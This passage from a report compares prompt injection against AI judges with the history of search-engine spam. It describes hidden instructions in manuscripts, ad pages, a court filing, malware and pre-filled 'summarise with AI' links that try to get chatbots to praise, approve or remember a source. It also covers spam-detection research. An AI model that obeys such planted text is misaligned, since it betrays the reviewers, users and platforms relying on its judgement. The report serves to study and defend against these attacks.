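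These tests also don't measure how well commands work on current search services. The main public tests of commands on live services, by Nestaas, Pfrommer and their colleagues, date from 2024.

### Hidden prompts in manuscripts

Reported incidents are harder to interpret than planned trials because people tend to learn only about the attempts that someone caught. Injections that succeed unnoticed go unreported, as do most that fail. Many reports also come from companies that sell detection or screening tools and benefit when a threat looks serious.

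The best-documented incidents involve academic papers. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a public archive of papers. For *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2026) searched for similar wording and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had. The hidden instructions were in white text or tiny fonts.

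| What the hidden text requested | Papers |
|---|---|
| A positive review | 10 |
| A recommendation to accept the paper | 3 |
| Both | 2 |
| A detailed outline of strengths to praise and trivial faults to mention | 3 |

Seven of the papers contained exactly the same sentence. Lin thinks this suggests that authors copied from one another rather than each devising a deception.

The search found no cases on four other preprint archives or in published papers. But it relied on known phrases, and authors could have removed the text before making a manuscript public. The 18 cases therefore show that the practice existed, but they are almost no help in estimating how common it was among papers under review.

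At least one author called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would ask for something that exposes the reviewer without helping the author, such as a review of a different paper, but all 18 texts asked for favourable treatment. Asking for a glowing review also makes a poor trap, since an enthusiastic human could have written one.

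No public evidence shows that any of these papers got a better review because of the hidden text. In Lin's informal tests, such prompts made no difference when the user had explicitly asked for criticism. Laboratory tests have found effects ranging from none to large, depending on the model, the text and the reviewer's request.

### How conferences and publishers responded

The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) said in July 2025 that hiding text to get a favourable review was scientific misconduct, even though their reviewers weren't supposed to use language models. Publishers' rules on reviewers' use of AI varied. According to Lin, Elsevier banned it at the time, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Of 100 leading medical journals, 46 banned it, 32 allowed it under conditions and 22 gave no guidance.

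The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added an official AI-written review for every paper submitted to its 2026 conference. Authors who know that a model will read their manuscript are more tempted to hide text in it. The association left scores out of the AI reviews and had people make the final decisions, which limited what an author could gain from hidden text.

In 2026, ICML used hidden text to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model and then used one. The organisers put instructions in the PDFs they sent out, telling any model that read a paper to include particular phrases in its review. In March they announced that they had rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the agreement.

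This is probably the best public evidence that hidden commands in documents work in ordinary use. The reviewers chose their own chatbots, the chatbots followed the hidden instruction, and the reviewers submitted the result without noticing. But adding a harmless phrase doesn't conflict with a request to review a paper, whereas praising a weak paper might. The organisers also couldn't count reviewers whose chatbots ignored the instruction or warned them about it, so the success rate is unknown.

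### A scam page aimed at an advertisement reviewer

In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a web page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden text meant to replace the instructions of an AI system that reviews advertisements. The text also claimed that a compliance team had already approved the content. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, calls this the first reported case of its kind.

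Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed advertisement checker, and its report doesn't identify an advertising platform that reviewed the page. A heading in the report calls the case an AI ad review "bypass", but the evidence shows only that a scammer thought the attempt worthwhile.

Unit 42 classes this kind of attack as high severity. It based its ratings on what attackers intended because it had little information about which methods worked. It also found hidden text meant to make AI systems recommend a phishing site that imitated a betting company. The report concludes that attackers are actively using prompt injection, which is true in the sense that they are attempting it. It also lists four Palo Alto Networks products that offer protection. The company's commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence of harm before accepting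 the severity ratings, though not a reason to doubt that the scam page existed.

### Recommendation poisoning

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on what they called *AI recommendation poisoning*, a way to influence a chatbot's recommendations through its memory. Some websites have a button to summarise the page with AI, which opens the visitor's own chatbot with a prompt already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the prompt also told the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies.

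Here the injected text arrives as if the user had typed it, whereas most of the injected text described so far sits in the item that the model judges. Developers train chatbots to follow their users, and a safeguard that tells the model to distrust web pages wouldn't necessarily apply. If the chatbot saves the instruction, it could also affect a later conversation in which the user compares the company with its competitors.

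Microsoft's count is good evidence that ordinary businesses were trying this, because the instructions were visible in the links. It doesn't show how often a chatbot saved the instructions or changed a recommendation because of them. Microsoft sells security software too, which could be a reason to exaggerate the threat, but it also makes one of the chatbots these prompts could target, so it has some reason not to.

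### Hidden text in a court filing

In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion in a Connecticut court. The motion contained instructions in tiny white text for any AI model that read it to agree with him and help reverse an earlier ruling by the court clerk. *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court*, an analysis by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white spaces while going through the filings on paper.

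Elliott said he was auditing the court's AI systems as a "dutiful citizen". As with the manuscripts, the text was a request for a result that would benefit its author, which an audit wouldn't need. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) recounts that Elliott hid more text, mostly jokes, after the court warned him. The judge called the conduct "serious litigation abuse", according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). On August 6 the judge withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott can continue the case but must bring paper documents to the clerk's office.

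None of the accounts report that a model followed the text, or that the court used a model to decide motions. The opposing lawyers were another possible target, since law firms often have AI summarise incoming documents. Harris Beach Murtha says that even optical character recognition, which works from an image of the page, picks up white text. In Keuper's tests, however, white text was lost in conversion from page images.

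The judge found no earlier American decision on such conduct and looked to a case in a Brazilian labour court, where, according to Techdirt, lawyers had been fined earlier in the year for trying the same thing. Courts can punish this behaviour more easily than search engines can, because they know who filed each document and can hold that person to a duty of honesty. The Connecticut sanction also removed the means of attack, since scanning a printed page does not recover invisible text.

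### Software that addresses its scanner

Malware writers have also tried to influence the models that inspect their software. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a malware sample containing an instruction for AI models to report that they had found nothing harmful. Check Point tested the sample on two OpenAI models, and neither followed the instruction. The malware looked unfinished, so it may have been an experiment.

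In December 2025, another security company, Koi Security, reported that a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, imitated a popular code-checking tool. The package contained a sentence, addressed to any AI reader, that described the code as legitimate and tested. The sentence had no effect when the program ran, so its only plausible purpose was to influence a scanner. Neither company showed that such text had caused a scanner in actual use to approve malicious code.

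Both companies sell products that detect malicious software, but Check Point's report is more credible because it includes a failed attack. A malware scanner has an advantage over a search service that has to judge a false claim about a product, because the scanner can run the program in isolation and observe what it does. That evidence doesn't depend on anything the program's author wrote to the model.

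## How search engines fought spam

Web search engines, like malware scanners, need evidence that an author can't simply write. At first they judged a page mainly by its own words. When authors exploited this, the engines gave more weight to evidence that seemed harder to fake, such as links from other people's pages, but spammers then learned to fake that too.

In *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define spamming as any deliberate action meant to make a page look more relevant or important than its true value justifies. They divide the methods into *boosting*, which raises a page's score, and *hiding*, which keeps people from noticing the boosting. A résumé that lists invented skills in white text uses both. Some marketers at the time called a page spam only if it ranked for unrelated queries. Under the paper's broader definition, a camera shop that collects links just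 to outrank other camera shops is also spamming.

### Keyword stuffing and hidden text

Early search engines matched the words in a query with the words on a page. A common formula, TF-IDF, multiplies two numbers for each query word on the page and adds up the results. *Term frequency* is the word's share of all the words on the page. *Inverse document frequency* is higher for words that few pages contain.

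In an example from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, "apple" accounts for 6 of a page's 30 words, a term frequency of 0.2. The word appears in 4 of 40 pages, which gives an inverse document frequency of 10. Multiplying the two gives the page a score of 2 for the query "apple". If the page's author adds "apple" another 20 times, the term frequency rises to 26/50 and the score to 5.2, but the reader learns nothing new.

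Some spammers repeated a word many times to help a page rank for one query, which is called *keyword stuffing*. People were already calling such tricks "spamdexing" in 1996. Other spammers added long lists of unrelated words, sometimes whole dictionaries, so that a page would match many rare queries with few competing results. When search engines began to filter out plain repetition, some spammers scattered their keywords through copied news articles.

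Spammers also put keywords in titles, web addresses and *meta tags*, which are labels in a page's code that visitors don't see. In response, search engines gave less weight to the places spammers abused most. By 2005 meta tags counted for little or nothing, and in 2009 Google announced that it didn't use the keywords meta tag for ranking. As a result, honest authors lost a way to describe their pages.

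A stuffed page looks strange to a visitor, so spammers often hid the extra words by giving them the same colour as the background.

### Links from other pages

*PageRank*, which Google's founders and two colleagues described in 1998, uses links to estimate how important a page is. A page gets a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it:

r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

Here r(p) is the score of page p, and the sum covers every page q that links to it. Each of those pages divides its score equally among its ω(q) outgoing links. N is the number of pages on the web, and α is a damping factor, usually 0.85. The last term gives every page the same small base score.

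Authors can't raise this score by adding words to their own pages. HITS, another link-based method from the same period, was easier to manipulate because one of its two scores rewarded a page for linking to important sites. Spammers could raise that score by linking to famous websites from their own pages, and some copied entire web directories to get thousands of such links at once.

Incoming links were harder to fake, but spammers could create pages that linked to their own sites. These *link farms* appeared in 1999, when marketers used them to keep sites in the index of Inktomi, a search engine that dropped pages with few incoming links. Link farms also raised PageRank scores. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15/N, where N is the total number of pages. If a spammer makes 100 such pages and each links only to a target page, the target scores 0.15/N + 0.85 × 100 × 0.15/N, which is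 86 times as much.

Link farms were once too expensive for most spammers, but Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that they were very common by 2005 because registering and hosting websites had become much cheaper. Links had been good evidence of a page's quality partly because websites cost money, so they became weaker evidence as the price fell.

Spammers also got links from pages they didn't own. They posted links in blog comments, slipped them into directories, exchanged them with other spammers or paid for them. Some bought expired web addresses that other sites still linked to. Others published something useful, such as copies of software manuals, and hid links to their spam on the same pages. People who linked to the manuals unknowingly helped the spam rank higher.

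In 2005, Google introduced "nofollow", a label that site owners can add to links in visitors' comments so that the links don't count towards the rank of the pages they point to. This removed the ranking benefit of comment spam on sites that used the label, but it couldn't help with links that site owners had sold.

### Looking for mass-produced pages

Spammers needed software to produce thousands of pages, and the software left patterns in them. In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (2004), Fetterly, Manasse and Najork proposed finding spam by looking for statistical outliers. They measured properties of a large collection of pages, such as link counts and how often the content changed, and found that pages with very unusual values were highly likely to be spam.

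A patent application by the same three researchers, *Content evaluation* (Manasse, Fetterly and Najork, 2006), explains the tests. One of them counts how many pages have each number of incoming links. These counts normally fall along a smooth curve as the number of links rises. In the application's example, the curve predicts about 2,000 pages with exactly 1,001 incoming links, but the collection contains 369,457. So many unrelated authors would be very unlikely to end up with the same number, so software probably generated nearly all of these pages.

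Other tests flag websites whose pages all have almost the same number of words, pages that change almost completely from week to week, and large groups of near-identical pages. Thousands of site names that lead to a single machine are also suspicious, but Manasse and colleagues note that legitimate services, such as those that host personal pages, can show the same pattern. An outlier therefore justifies inspecting a site but does not prove that it is spam. Spammers who know about these tests can also evade them easily by using software to vary the number of links or words on each page.

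### Combining many weak signs

The three researchers then joined a larger study of the text of web pages, *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006). The team took a random sample of 17,168 English-language pages from a collection that Microsoft's search engine had gathered in August 2004. They inspected each sampled page by hand and labelled 2,364 (13.8%) as spam.

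They then looked for measurable differences between the spam and the other pages. Spam pages tended to have longer titles and longer words, and their word sequences were often unusually common or unusually rare. One of the most useful measures was how much a page could be compressed. A compression program replaces repeated text with a short reference to its first appearance, so it shrinks a page full of repeated keywords more than an ordinary page. Of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their original size or less, 70% were spam.

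Ntoulas and colleagues compared the length of a page's "visible" text with the size of its whole file, and found that spam was more common among pages with a high share of visible text. Spammers are known for hiding text, but this measure would have counted white words on a white background as visible. The researchers think many spam pages scored high because their makers were writing for search engines and didn't bother with layout code.

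No single measure found most of the spam without also flagging many legitimate pages. The researchers therefore trained a *decision tree*, a program that labels each page by putting it through a series of tests. They also trained ten trees in sequence, with each new tree giving more weight to the pages that earlier ones had mislabeled, and combined their votes. The table shows the results on pages not used in training.

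| Method | Spam caught | Flagged pages that were spam | Honest pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression alone | 27.9% | 64.5% | 2.5% |
| One decision tree | 82.1% | 84.2% | 2.5% |
| Ten trees combined | 86.2% | 91.1% | 1.3% |

The combined trees misjudged 526 pages, or 3.1%. These are good results for spam from 2004, but if only 1% of pages were spam, most flags would be wrong, as with the guard for product listings. The test pages also came from the same month as the training pages, so spammers had no chance to adapt to the classifier.

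Ntoulas and colleagues expected spammers to adapt. Adding common words would defeat one of their tests, but they thought it would be fairly hard to defeat all of them at once. "Victory does not require perfection", they wrote, because a detector only has to catch enough spam to make spamming unprofitable. They hoped to make effective spam more expensive than genuine content. That has become harder, because a language model can write a fluent page for almost nothing, without the repetition and odd word sequences that these tests detect.

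### Good words in email

Email filters that add up the evidence from individual words, like the one Dalvi and colleagues tested, had a similar weakness. In a *good word attack*, the spammer adds innocent words to outweigh the suspicious ones and leaves the sales pitch unchanged.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), tested this on two kinds of filter trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The table shows roughly how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

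| Spammer's access | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 words | 149 words |
| Can send test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

Finding the most effective words took more than 60,000 test messages on average, which would be worthwhile only for a spammer with millions of emails to send. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers already used them so often. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter when nobody attacked, but it was easier to fool once the attacker could test it. Better ordinary performance also didn't make many of the language-model rankers more resistant to attack.

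Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found. After they retrained the filters on altered messages, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack. However, the spammer in this test kept using the same list of words. The test shows that a filter can recover from an attack it has been trained on, but a real spammer would look for new words, and the filter would have to learn them faster than the spammer could find them.

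### Showing the crawler a different page

Content tests can check only the page that the search engine receives. A *crawler*, the program that collects pages for a search engine, usually gives its name when it requests a page. In *cloaking*, a spammer's server recognises the crawler by that name or by its network address and sends it a page full of keywords, while human visitors get a different page without the spam. *Redirection* can have a similar effect. The visitor's browser loads the indexed page and immediately moves on to another.

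The simplest response is for the crawler to identify itself as an ordinary browser. This works against a server that checks only the crawler's name, but not against one that has a list of the search engine's network addresses. The engine therefore also needs to request pages from addresses that spammers don't associate with it.

A search engine can check for cloaking by comparing the page its crawler received with the page a user would see. A news site's front page may change within an hour, so the engine also needs to know roughly how much the page normally changes. Ntoulas and colleagues describe a method by Wu and Davison that looks at the words shared by three copies of a page. If two copies fetched in the same way are nearly identical but the third, fetched differently, has very different words, cloaking is a likely explanation.

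The two versions can differ for honest reasons. Some sites leave out menus and advertisements when they send a page to a crawler, which saves data and can help the engine index the useful content. The comparison therefore has to pick out differences that would mislead a searcher. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006) notes that few researchers had studied the problem by then, although there was already a good deal of research on spam in text and links. Zhang and colleagues later used a similar comparison on résumés.

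### TrustRank

Another approach was to look for signs that a site was honest. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, observed that good pages rarely link to spam, because the people who write them have little reason to. Spam pages often link to good ones, so only links from good pages are useful evidence that a site is honest.

TrustRank starts with a small set of *seeds*, sites that a person has checked. It uses almost the same formula as PageRank, but only the seeds receive a starting score, and all other pages get trust only through links. Trust shrinks with each step away from the seeds, and a page with many outgoing links passes less through each one.

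Suppose the web has four pages. A and B are honest and link to each other, while S1 and S2 are spam and link to each other. PageRank can't distinguish the two pairs, so it gives every page 0.25. If A is the only seed, the TrustRank equations for the honest pages are

A = 0.15 + 0.85 × B
B = 0.85 × A

These give A about 0.54 and B about 0.46. The spam pages get nothing, because no trusted page links to them.

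Now suppose the spammer pays B's owner for a link to S1. B then divides its score between A and S1, so some of B's trust passes to the spam pages.

| Page | PageRank | TrustRank | PageRank after the sale | TrustRank after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| S1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| S2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

S1 now has more trust than the seed. B passes S1 only about 0.08 directly, but S1 and S2 keep passing trust back and forth without returning any to the honest pages, so their trust builds up. B leaks so much trust to S1 because it has only two links. If B had 100 links, S1 would get only a hundredth of the trust that B passes on. Even in this extreme case, TrustRank gives the spam pages 57% of the total score, compared with 81% under PageRank.

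Under TrustRank, a farm of 100 new sites has no trust to pass on, however many links it contains. A spammer therefore has to buy a link from a site that people have checked, or from a site close to it in the link graph. Such a link probably costs more than one from a new site.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista. To choose seeds, they first ranked sites by how many others their links led to, but spam was common near the top because spammers had copied a large web directory. They then kept only sites listed in major directories, checked 1,250 by hand and chose 178 run by an identifiable organisation, such as a university or company.

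They then judged a separate sample of sites, of which 748 were usable and 135 were spam. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest of 20 PageRank groups were spam, while the top five TrustRank groups contained virtually none. TrustRank was much less useful further down the ranking. Good sites made up 86% of the sample in its top ten groups, only slightly more than the 82% in the sample as a whole.

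More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them a score of zero unless they were seeds. A new, honest site would score no better than spam until a trusted site linked to it. The test also took place before spammers had any reason to target trusted sites for links. *Topical TrustRank* (2006), a follow-up, states that no single method could detect every kind of spam.

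### Penalties for whole sites, and SpamBrain

Search engines also introduced harsher penalties for spam. An engine can demote or remove a whole site instead of a single spam page. In 2006, Google removed BMW's German website from its results for using *doorway pages*, keyword-filled pages that exist mainly to attract searchers and send them to another page. In September 2014, Google penalised private blog networks, which are groups of blogs that one owner uses to link to a main site.

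A search engine's threat to remove a site matters much less to a spammer with hundreds of cheap sites than to a carmaker, which can't easily give up its web address.

Penalties for bad links have another weakness, because a site's owner doesn't control who links to it. If bought links lowered a site's rank, a competitor could buy links to that site to hurt it, much as a rival could damage an earbud brand by putting a command in a review. A search engine can avoid this by ignoring the links instead of punishing the site. Google says its link spam updates remove the effects of spammy links, and that a site can't regain any ranking benefit it once got from them. The spammer loses the money spent on the links, and a competitor gains nothing by buying links to a rival's site.

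Google now also uses SpamBrain, which it describes as an AI-based spam-prevention system. Google's spam detection runs constantly, and the company announces notable improvements as "spam updates", some of which help SpamBrain catch new types of spam. A system that learns from examples can find combinations of signs that no engineer thought to test, but it still needs examples of each new trick or a similar one.

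Google advises owners whose sites drop after an update to review its spam policies. It doesn't tell them which signals SpamBrain uses, so the system is harder to evade, but an honest owner also has more trouble finding out what went wrong. If the owner makes changes, the site's ranking may improve once the automated systems have detected, over a period of months, that it follows the policies.

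## What the defences against search spam achieved

Several research teams measured how much spam got past these defences by repeating the same searches for months and following the results. Some also placed orders with the advertised shops to find out whether a defence had reduced the spammers' sales.

### Counterfeit shops in Google's results

Wang, Der and colleagues (2014), in *Search + Seizure*, studied shops that sold imitation luxury goods. From November 2013 to July 2014, they checked the top 100 Google results for 1,600 search terms covering 16 brands and product types. They found 2.8 million spam results leading to 7,484 shops. Most of these results were pages on hacked websites, cloaked so that only human visitors saw the shop.

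To estimate sales, the team started 1,408 orders at 290 shops and left before paying. The shops numbered their orders in sequence, so the difference between two test order numbers gave a rough count of the orders other people had placed in between. This overestimates sales, because some customers also leave before paying, but it shows when orders rise or fall.

Sales seemed to fall when spam pages dropped far down the rankings. A campaign that Wang and colleagues called KEY lost most of its places in the top 100 in mid-December 2013. Orders fell soon afterwards, and its shops stopped processing them. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the pages or the campaign had stopped promoting them. Another campaign almost vanished from the top ten for most of March 2014 but kept hundreds of results in the top 100, and its orders stayed high. Pushing spam off the first page may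 not be enough to reduce sales.

Google also put the warning "This site may be hacked" under some results, but only 2.5% of the spam results carried it. Google usually labelled only a hacked site's home page, while spammers often used its inner pages. Labelling every spam result from the sites Google had already labelled would have raised the share to only 3.7%, so the larger problem was that most hacked sites had no label. Where the researchers could measure the delay, a hacked site had been sending visitors to shops for 13 to 32 days on average before the warning appeared.

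Brand owners instead went to court to seize the shops' addresses, and two firms acting for them seized almost 40,000 in about two years. The researchers saw seizures at only 290 of the 7,484 shops, or 3.9%, and those shops had already been in the search results for seven to ten weeks on average. In 187 of the 290 cases, the spammers redirected their hacked pages to a new shop, typically within one or two weeks. One campaign moved its fake Chanel shop to a second address before a brand owner seized the first. A new address cost a few dollars, while the legal process to seize one could cost 50 to 100 times as much.

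Searchers' exposure to spam varied widely by brand. On each brand's worst day, spam filled 42% of the top 100 results for the jacket maker Moncler and 1.3% for the skincare brand Clarisonic. The first page usually had a smaller share of spam. For Beats headphones, spam peaked at 37% of the top 100 and 23% of the top ten. Moncler was an exception, with a peak of 40% in the top ten.

These weak results may partly reflect a lack of effort by defenders. For *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated an influential network of hacked sites that one operator used for search spam. They took the network's modest size and stable membership as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on it.

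### Pharmacy spam over four years

Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014), in *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, followed Google results for 218 drug-related searches from April 2010 to September 2013. Hacked sites that redirected visitors, usually to unlicensed pharmacies, grew from around 30% of results in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012, then declined. Licensed pharmacies made up 0.2% of results. Redirecting sites were the largest group even in searches for medical information, such as a drug's side effects, so the spam also reached people who weren't looking for illegal sales.

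In February 2011, Google changed its ranking to demote low-quality pages. Over the next 30 days, the share of results that redirected fell by 2.3 percentage points. The share was 15.5 points higher in June than in April, so spammers seem to have adapted within months.

Google then tried to withhold information that the spammers relied on. A hacked site could see which words each visitor had searched for and redirect only the ones looking for drugs. Between October 2011 and March 2012, Google gradually stopped passing on those words, but redirects rose by another 9.9 points. The researchers changed how they collected data during this period, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

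Redirects levelled off and fell only after Firefox, Safari and Chrome had made encrypted search the default, which hid most people's search words. Chrome, the last to switch, did so in January 2013. Leontiadis and colleagues don't claim that this caused the decline. Direct links to unlicensed pharmacies also became more common as redirects fell, so some of the spam had probably just changed form.

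Website owners and search engines got faster at dealing with hacked sites. The median time before a site stopped redirecting visitors or left the results fell from about 30 days to about 15. But the number of hacked sites per 100 results rose from about one to nearly four by late 2012, which outweighed the improvement.

The spammers were vulnerable because many hacked sites passed visitors through intermediary servers concentrated on a few hosting networks. When an American cloud company stopped hosting these servers in 2013, some moved to a Dutch network. Leontiadis and colleagues suggest that the hosts should act together, but nobody tried this during the study. Liao (2016) also found that cloud companies acting alone had limited success in removing spam pages aimed at rare searches, although the spammers in one campaign earned only about $400 a month each.

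### Cutting off the money

Spammers who sell goods need a bank that will accept card payments. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied email spam for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software in 2010, and bought products to trace the payments. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam advertising them. Spammers could replace a web address in minutes for less than a dollar, but a new bank account took days or weeks to arrange. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that banks were the best place to intervene, but they only modelled the effect of doing so.

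*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) measured the effect when software and drug companies began to complain to the card networks. A company would buy a counterfeit product to identify the seller's bank account, and the card network would then press the bank to close the account. The researchers compared 48 accounts that drew complaints with 185 that didn't. After each account fell out of use, they checked what happened when they next tried to buy from the same sales organisation.

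| Next purchase | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
| Went through another bank | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to leave their banks. Banks hold back part of a risky seller's revenue and may keep it when they close the account, so in many cases the seller could lose more than $1 million. The table is weaker evidence that complaints put sellers out of business, because only 16 software accounts received a complaint, and medicine sellers were no more likely to stop after a complaint than without one.

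For pirated software, though, there is other evidence of a collapse. One sales organisation told its spammers in November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum later wrote that all such organisations had shut. Savage (2013), who worked on both payment studies, put the share that had closed at 90%. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of the complaining company, which went after every seller and each new account. Two sellers kept their banks by dropping that company's products, though they continued to pirate others.

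Medicine sellers adapted better. Some replaced brand names with generic ones, disguised the type of sale or asked new customers for photo identification to keep out investigators. These precautions also hurt sales, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. McCoy (2016) reports that by 2016 payment processors for counterfeiters had built systems to block test purchases and were sharing blacklists.

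### Product reviews on three search engines

In *A Longitudinal Investigation of SEO Spam in Search Engines*, Bevendorff and Wiegmann (2024) studied a less criminal kind of spam by tracking 7,392 product-review searches for a year on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Pages that ranked higher tended to be more heavily optimised for search engines and to have more affiliate links, which pay the site a commission on sales. They also showed signs of poorer writing. Affiliate links aren't spam in themselves, since a careful reviewer can also earn a commission, but they give a site a reason to seek a higher ranking.

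The study's findings on Google were mixed. Text quality declined on all three search engines, which fits the headline of 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*. But a passage quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2024) describes some improvement in the amount of affiliate spam on Google. Changes to ranking had only "a temporary positive effect", according to the study as quoted by Fast Company Middle East, because spam sites found new ways to climb back.

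### What outsiders can't check

Each of the search studies counted spam that had reached the results. Researchers couldn't see the pages that Google had already removed or ranked too low to appear, so their figures don't show how bad the results would have been without defences.

Google can count the pages it removes, but outsiders can't check whether those pages were spam or how much spam it missed. Its figure of 8.3 billion advertisements blocked or removed in 2025 has the same weakness. That number could rise because Google caught a larger share of bad advertisements or because scammers submitted more of them. A proper check would need a random sample of the items Google had judged, including those it rejected.

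Defences against search spam kept it away from many searchers and made spamming harder, because spammers had to hack more sites and keep spare addresses ready. The defences didn't eliminate spam, and their gains often faded within months unless defenders kept finding and blocking new methods.

### Google's rules for AI answers

On 15 May 2026, Google extended the wording of its spam policies to cover its AI-written answers. Schwartz explains in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* that the earlier definition of spam mentioned only deceiving users and manipulating rankings. The definition now also includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. A spam update followed in June.

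The new wording doesn't define exactly when promotion becomes manipulation. Schwartz warns that some current advice on getting cited by AI search may break the rules. The rules also apply only to Google Search, so a page that Google removes could still influence another company's chatbot.

Enforcement is difficult even within Google Search. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, points to the Cornell Tech study of planted comments. A planted recommendation may be a dozen words in a long, otherwise honest discussion. If Google demotes the whole page, searchers lose the honest comments too. The person who planted the recommendation doesn't own the site and has little to lose beyond an account.

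Google's older rules were better suited to comments that contained links. Google treats promotional links in forum comments as spam, and sites can label them "nofollow". But a comment can influence an AI answer without a link, and there is no similar label to mark a comment as text that a model can read but should not rely on. Moderators could delete the comment if they recognised it as promotion, but it may look just like a satisfied customer's recommendation.

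Neither the policy nor the June update is evidence that Google's AI answers now repeat fewer planted claims. Researchers could test this by planting similar harmless articles before and after an update, as Liu and colleagues did in their trial on ten services, and comparing how often the answers repeat their claims.

### Defences that carry over

Of the defences against search spam, the ban on hidden text is the easiest to apply to prompt injection. Google forbids sites from hiding text from visitors to manipulate search, but it allows text in folding menus and text for screen readers, which have honest uses. An employer or a journal could apply much the same rule to PDFs without Google's resources. The cheaper of the two detectors used on hireEZ's résumés already does this, at very little cost.

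Penalties also work for some language-model judges. A marketplace can ban a seller, much as a search engine removes a site. If it also handles the seller's payments, it can stop them, as banks could with counterfeiters. These penalties have the same limits as those of search engines, because banned sellers can easily open new accounts and rivals can sabotage honest sellers to get them penalised.

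Penalties can also face legal challenges. Google penalises pages by outside companies that rank well mainly because a respected site hosts them, such as casino advertising on a medical site. The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam efforts. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* calls the investigation misguided and says that a German court dismissed a similar claim. Under its current rules, Google doesn't apply penalties for this practice to results shown in the European Economic Area, but it may rank the pages there separately from the host site.

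Evidence from outside the item being ranked or graded is useful to any judge that can get it, as long as it stays hard to fake. A shopping assistant, for example, can use data on sales and returns. Customer reviews may lose their value, as links did, now that a language model can write them for almost nothing.

### Where the old defences fit badly

Visible persuasive text is the hardest case. Google forbids publishing large numbers of pages with little value to users, including pages made with generative AI, but this rule doesn't cover a single well-written listing that exaggerates how quiet a vacuum cleaner is. An operator with noise measurements could check the claim, but it can't treat favourable writing as a violation without punishing ordinary marketing.

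Bans are less of a deterrent to one-off authors. A job applicant may never apply to the same employer again, so a ban from that employer matters little. A hiring platform could enforce a ban across many employers, which would be a stronger deterrent but would also do much more harm to someone who unknowingly used a template containing hidden text. Researchers are easier to deter because they submit papers under their real names and expect to submit again.

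A single author also leaves fewer traces. Search engines could look for patterns across mass-produced pages, and Wang and colleagues grouped pages into campaigns by similarities in their code. One altered résumé gives a detector no such pattern unless many applicants copy the same text.

Small operators lack the data that made many of these defences work. A single employer would probably receive only a few injected résumés for each job, far too few to train a detector. It has nothing like a map of links across the web, and it may not notice when applicants change their methods. The employer could buy a detector from a company that sees millions of résumés, but would have to trust that company's figures, much as searchers have to trust Google's.

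### Search spam again, or a new problem?

There is a good case that prompt injection against these models is another form of search spam. Authors have the same aim as before, and many use the same methods. Applicants hid keywords in résumés long before employers used language models, and most of the injected résumés at hireEZ still contained no command. When a search engine demotes a page, a model that relies on its results is also less likely to read it. The attacks that worked best on Claude Sonnet 5 were false claims, which search engines have dealt with from the start.

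On this view, a model doesn't have to resist every attack to be useful. Spammers kept beating search engines' individual defences for decades, but most people could still find what they wanted. Operators of language-model judges could aim for the same result by combining imperfect checks and updating them often. The pirated-software case also shows that defenders can sometimes do great damage to spammers without getting any better at recognising spam.

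The first opposing argument is that an injected command can do more than keyword stuffing could. Keyword stuffing raised a page's score, but the search engine still applied the same formula to every page. A successful command can replace the model's task, as it did in nearly every trial with some rankers.

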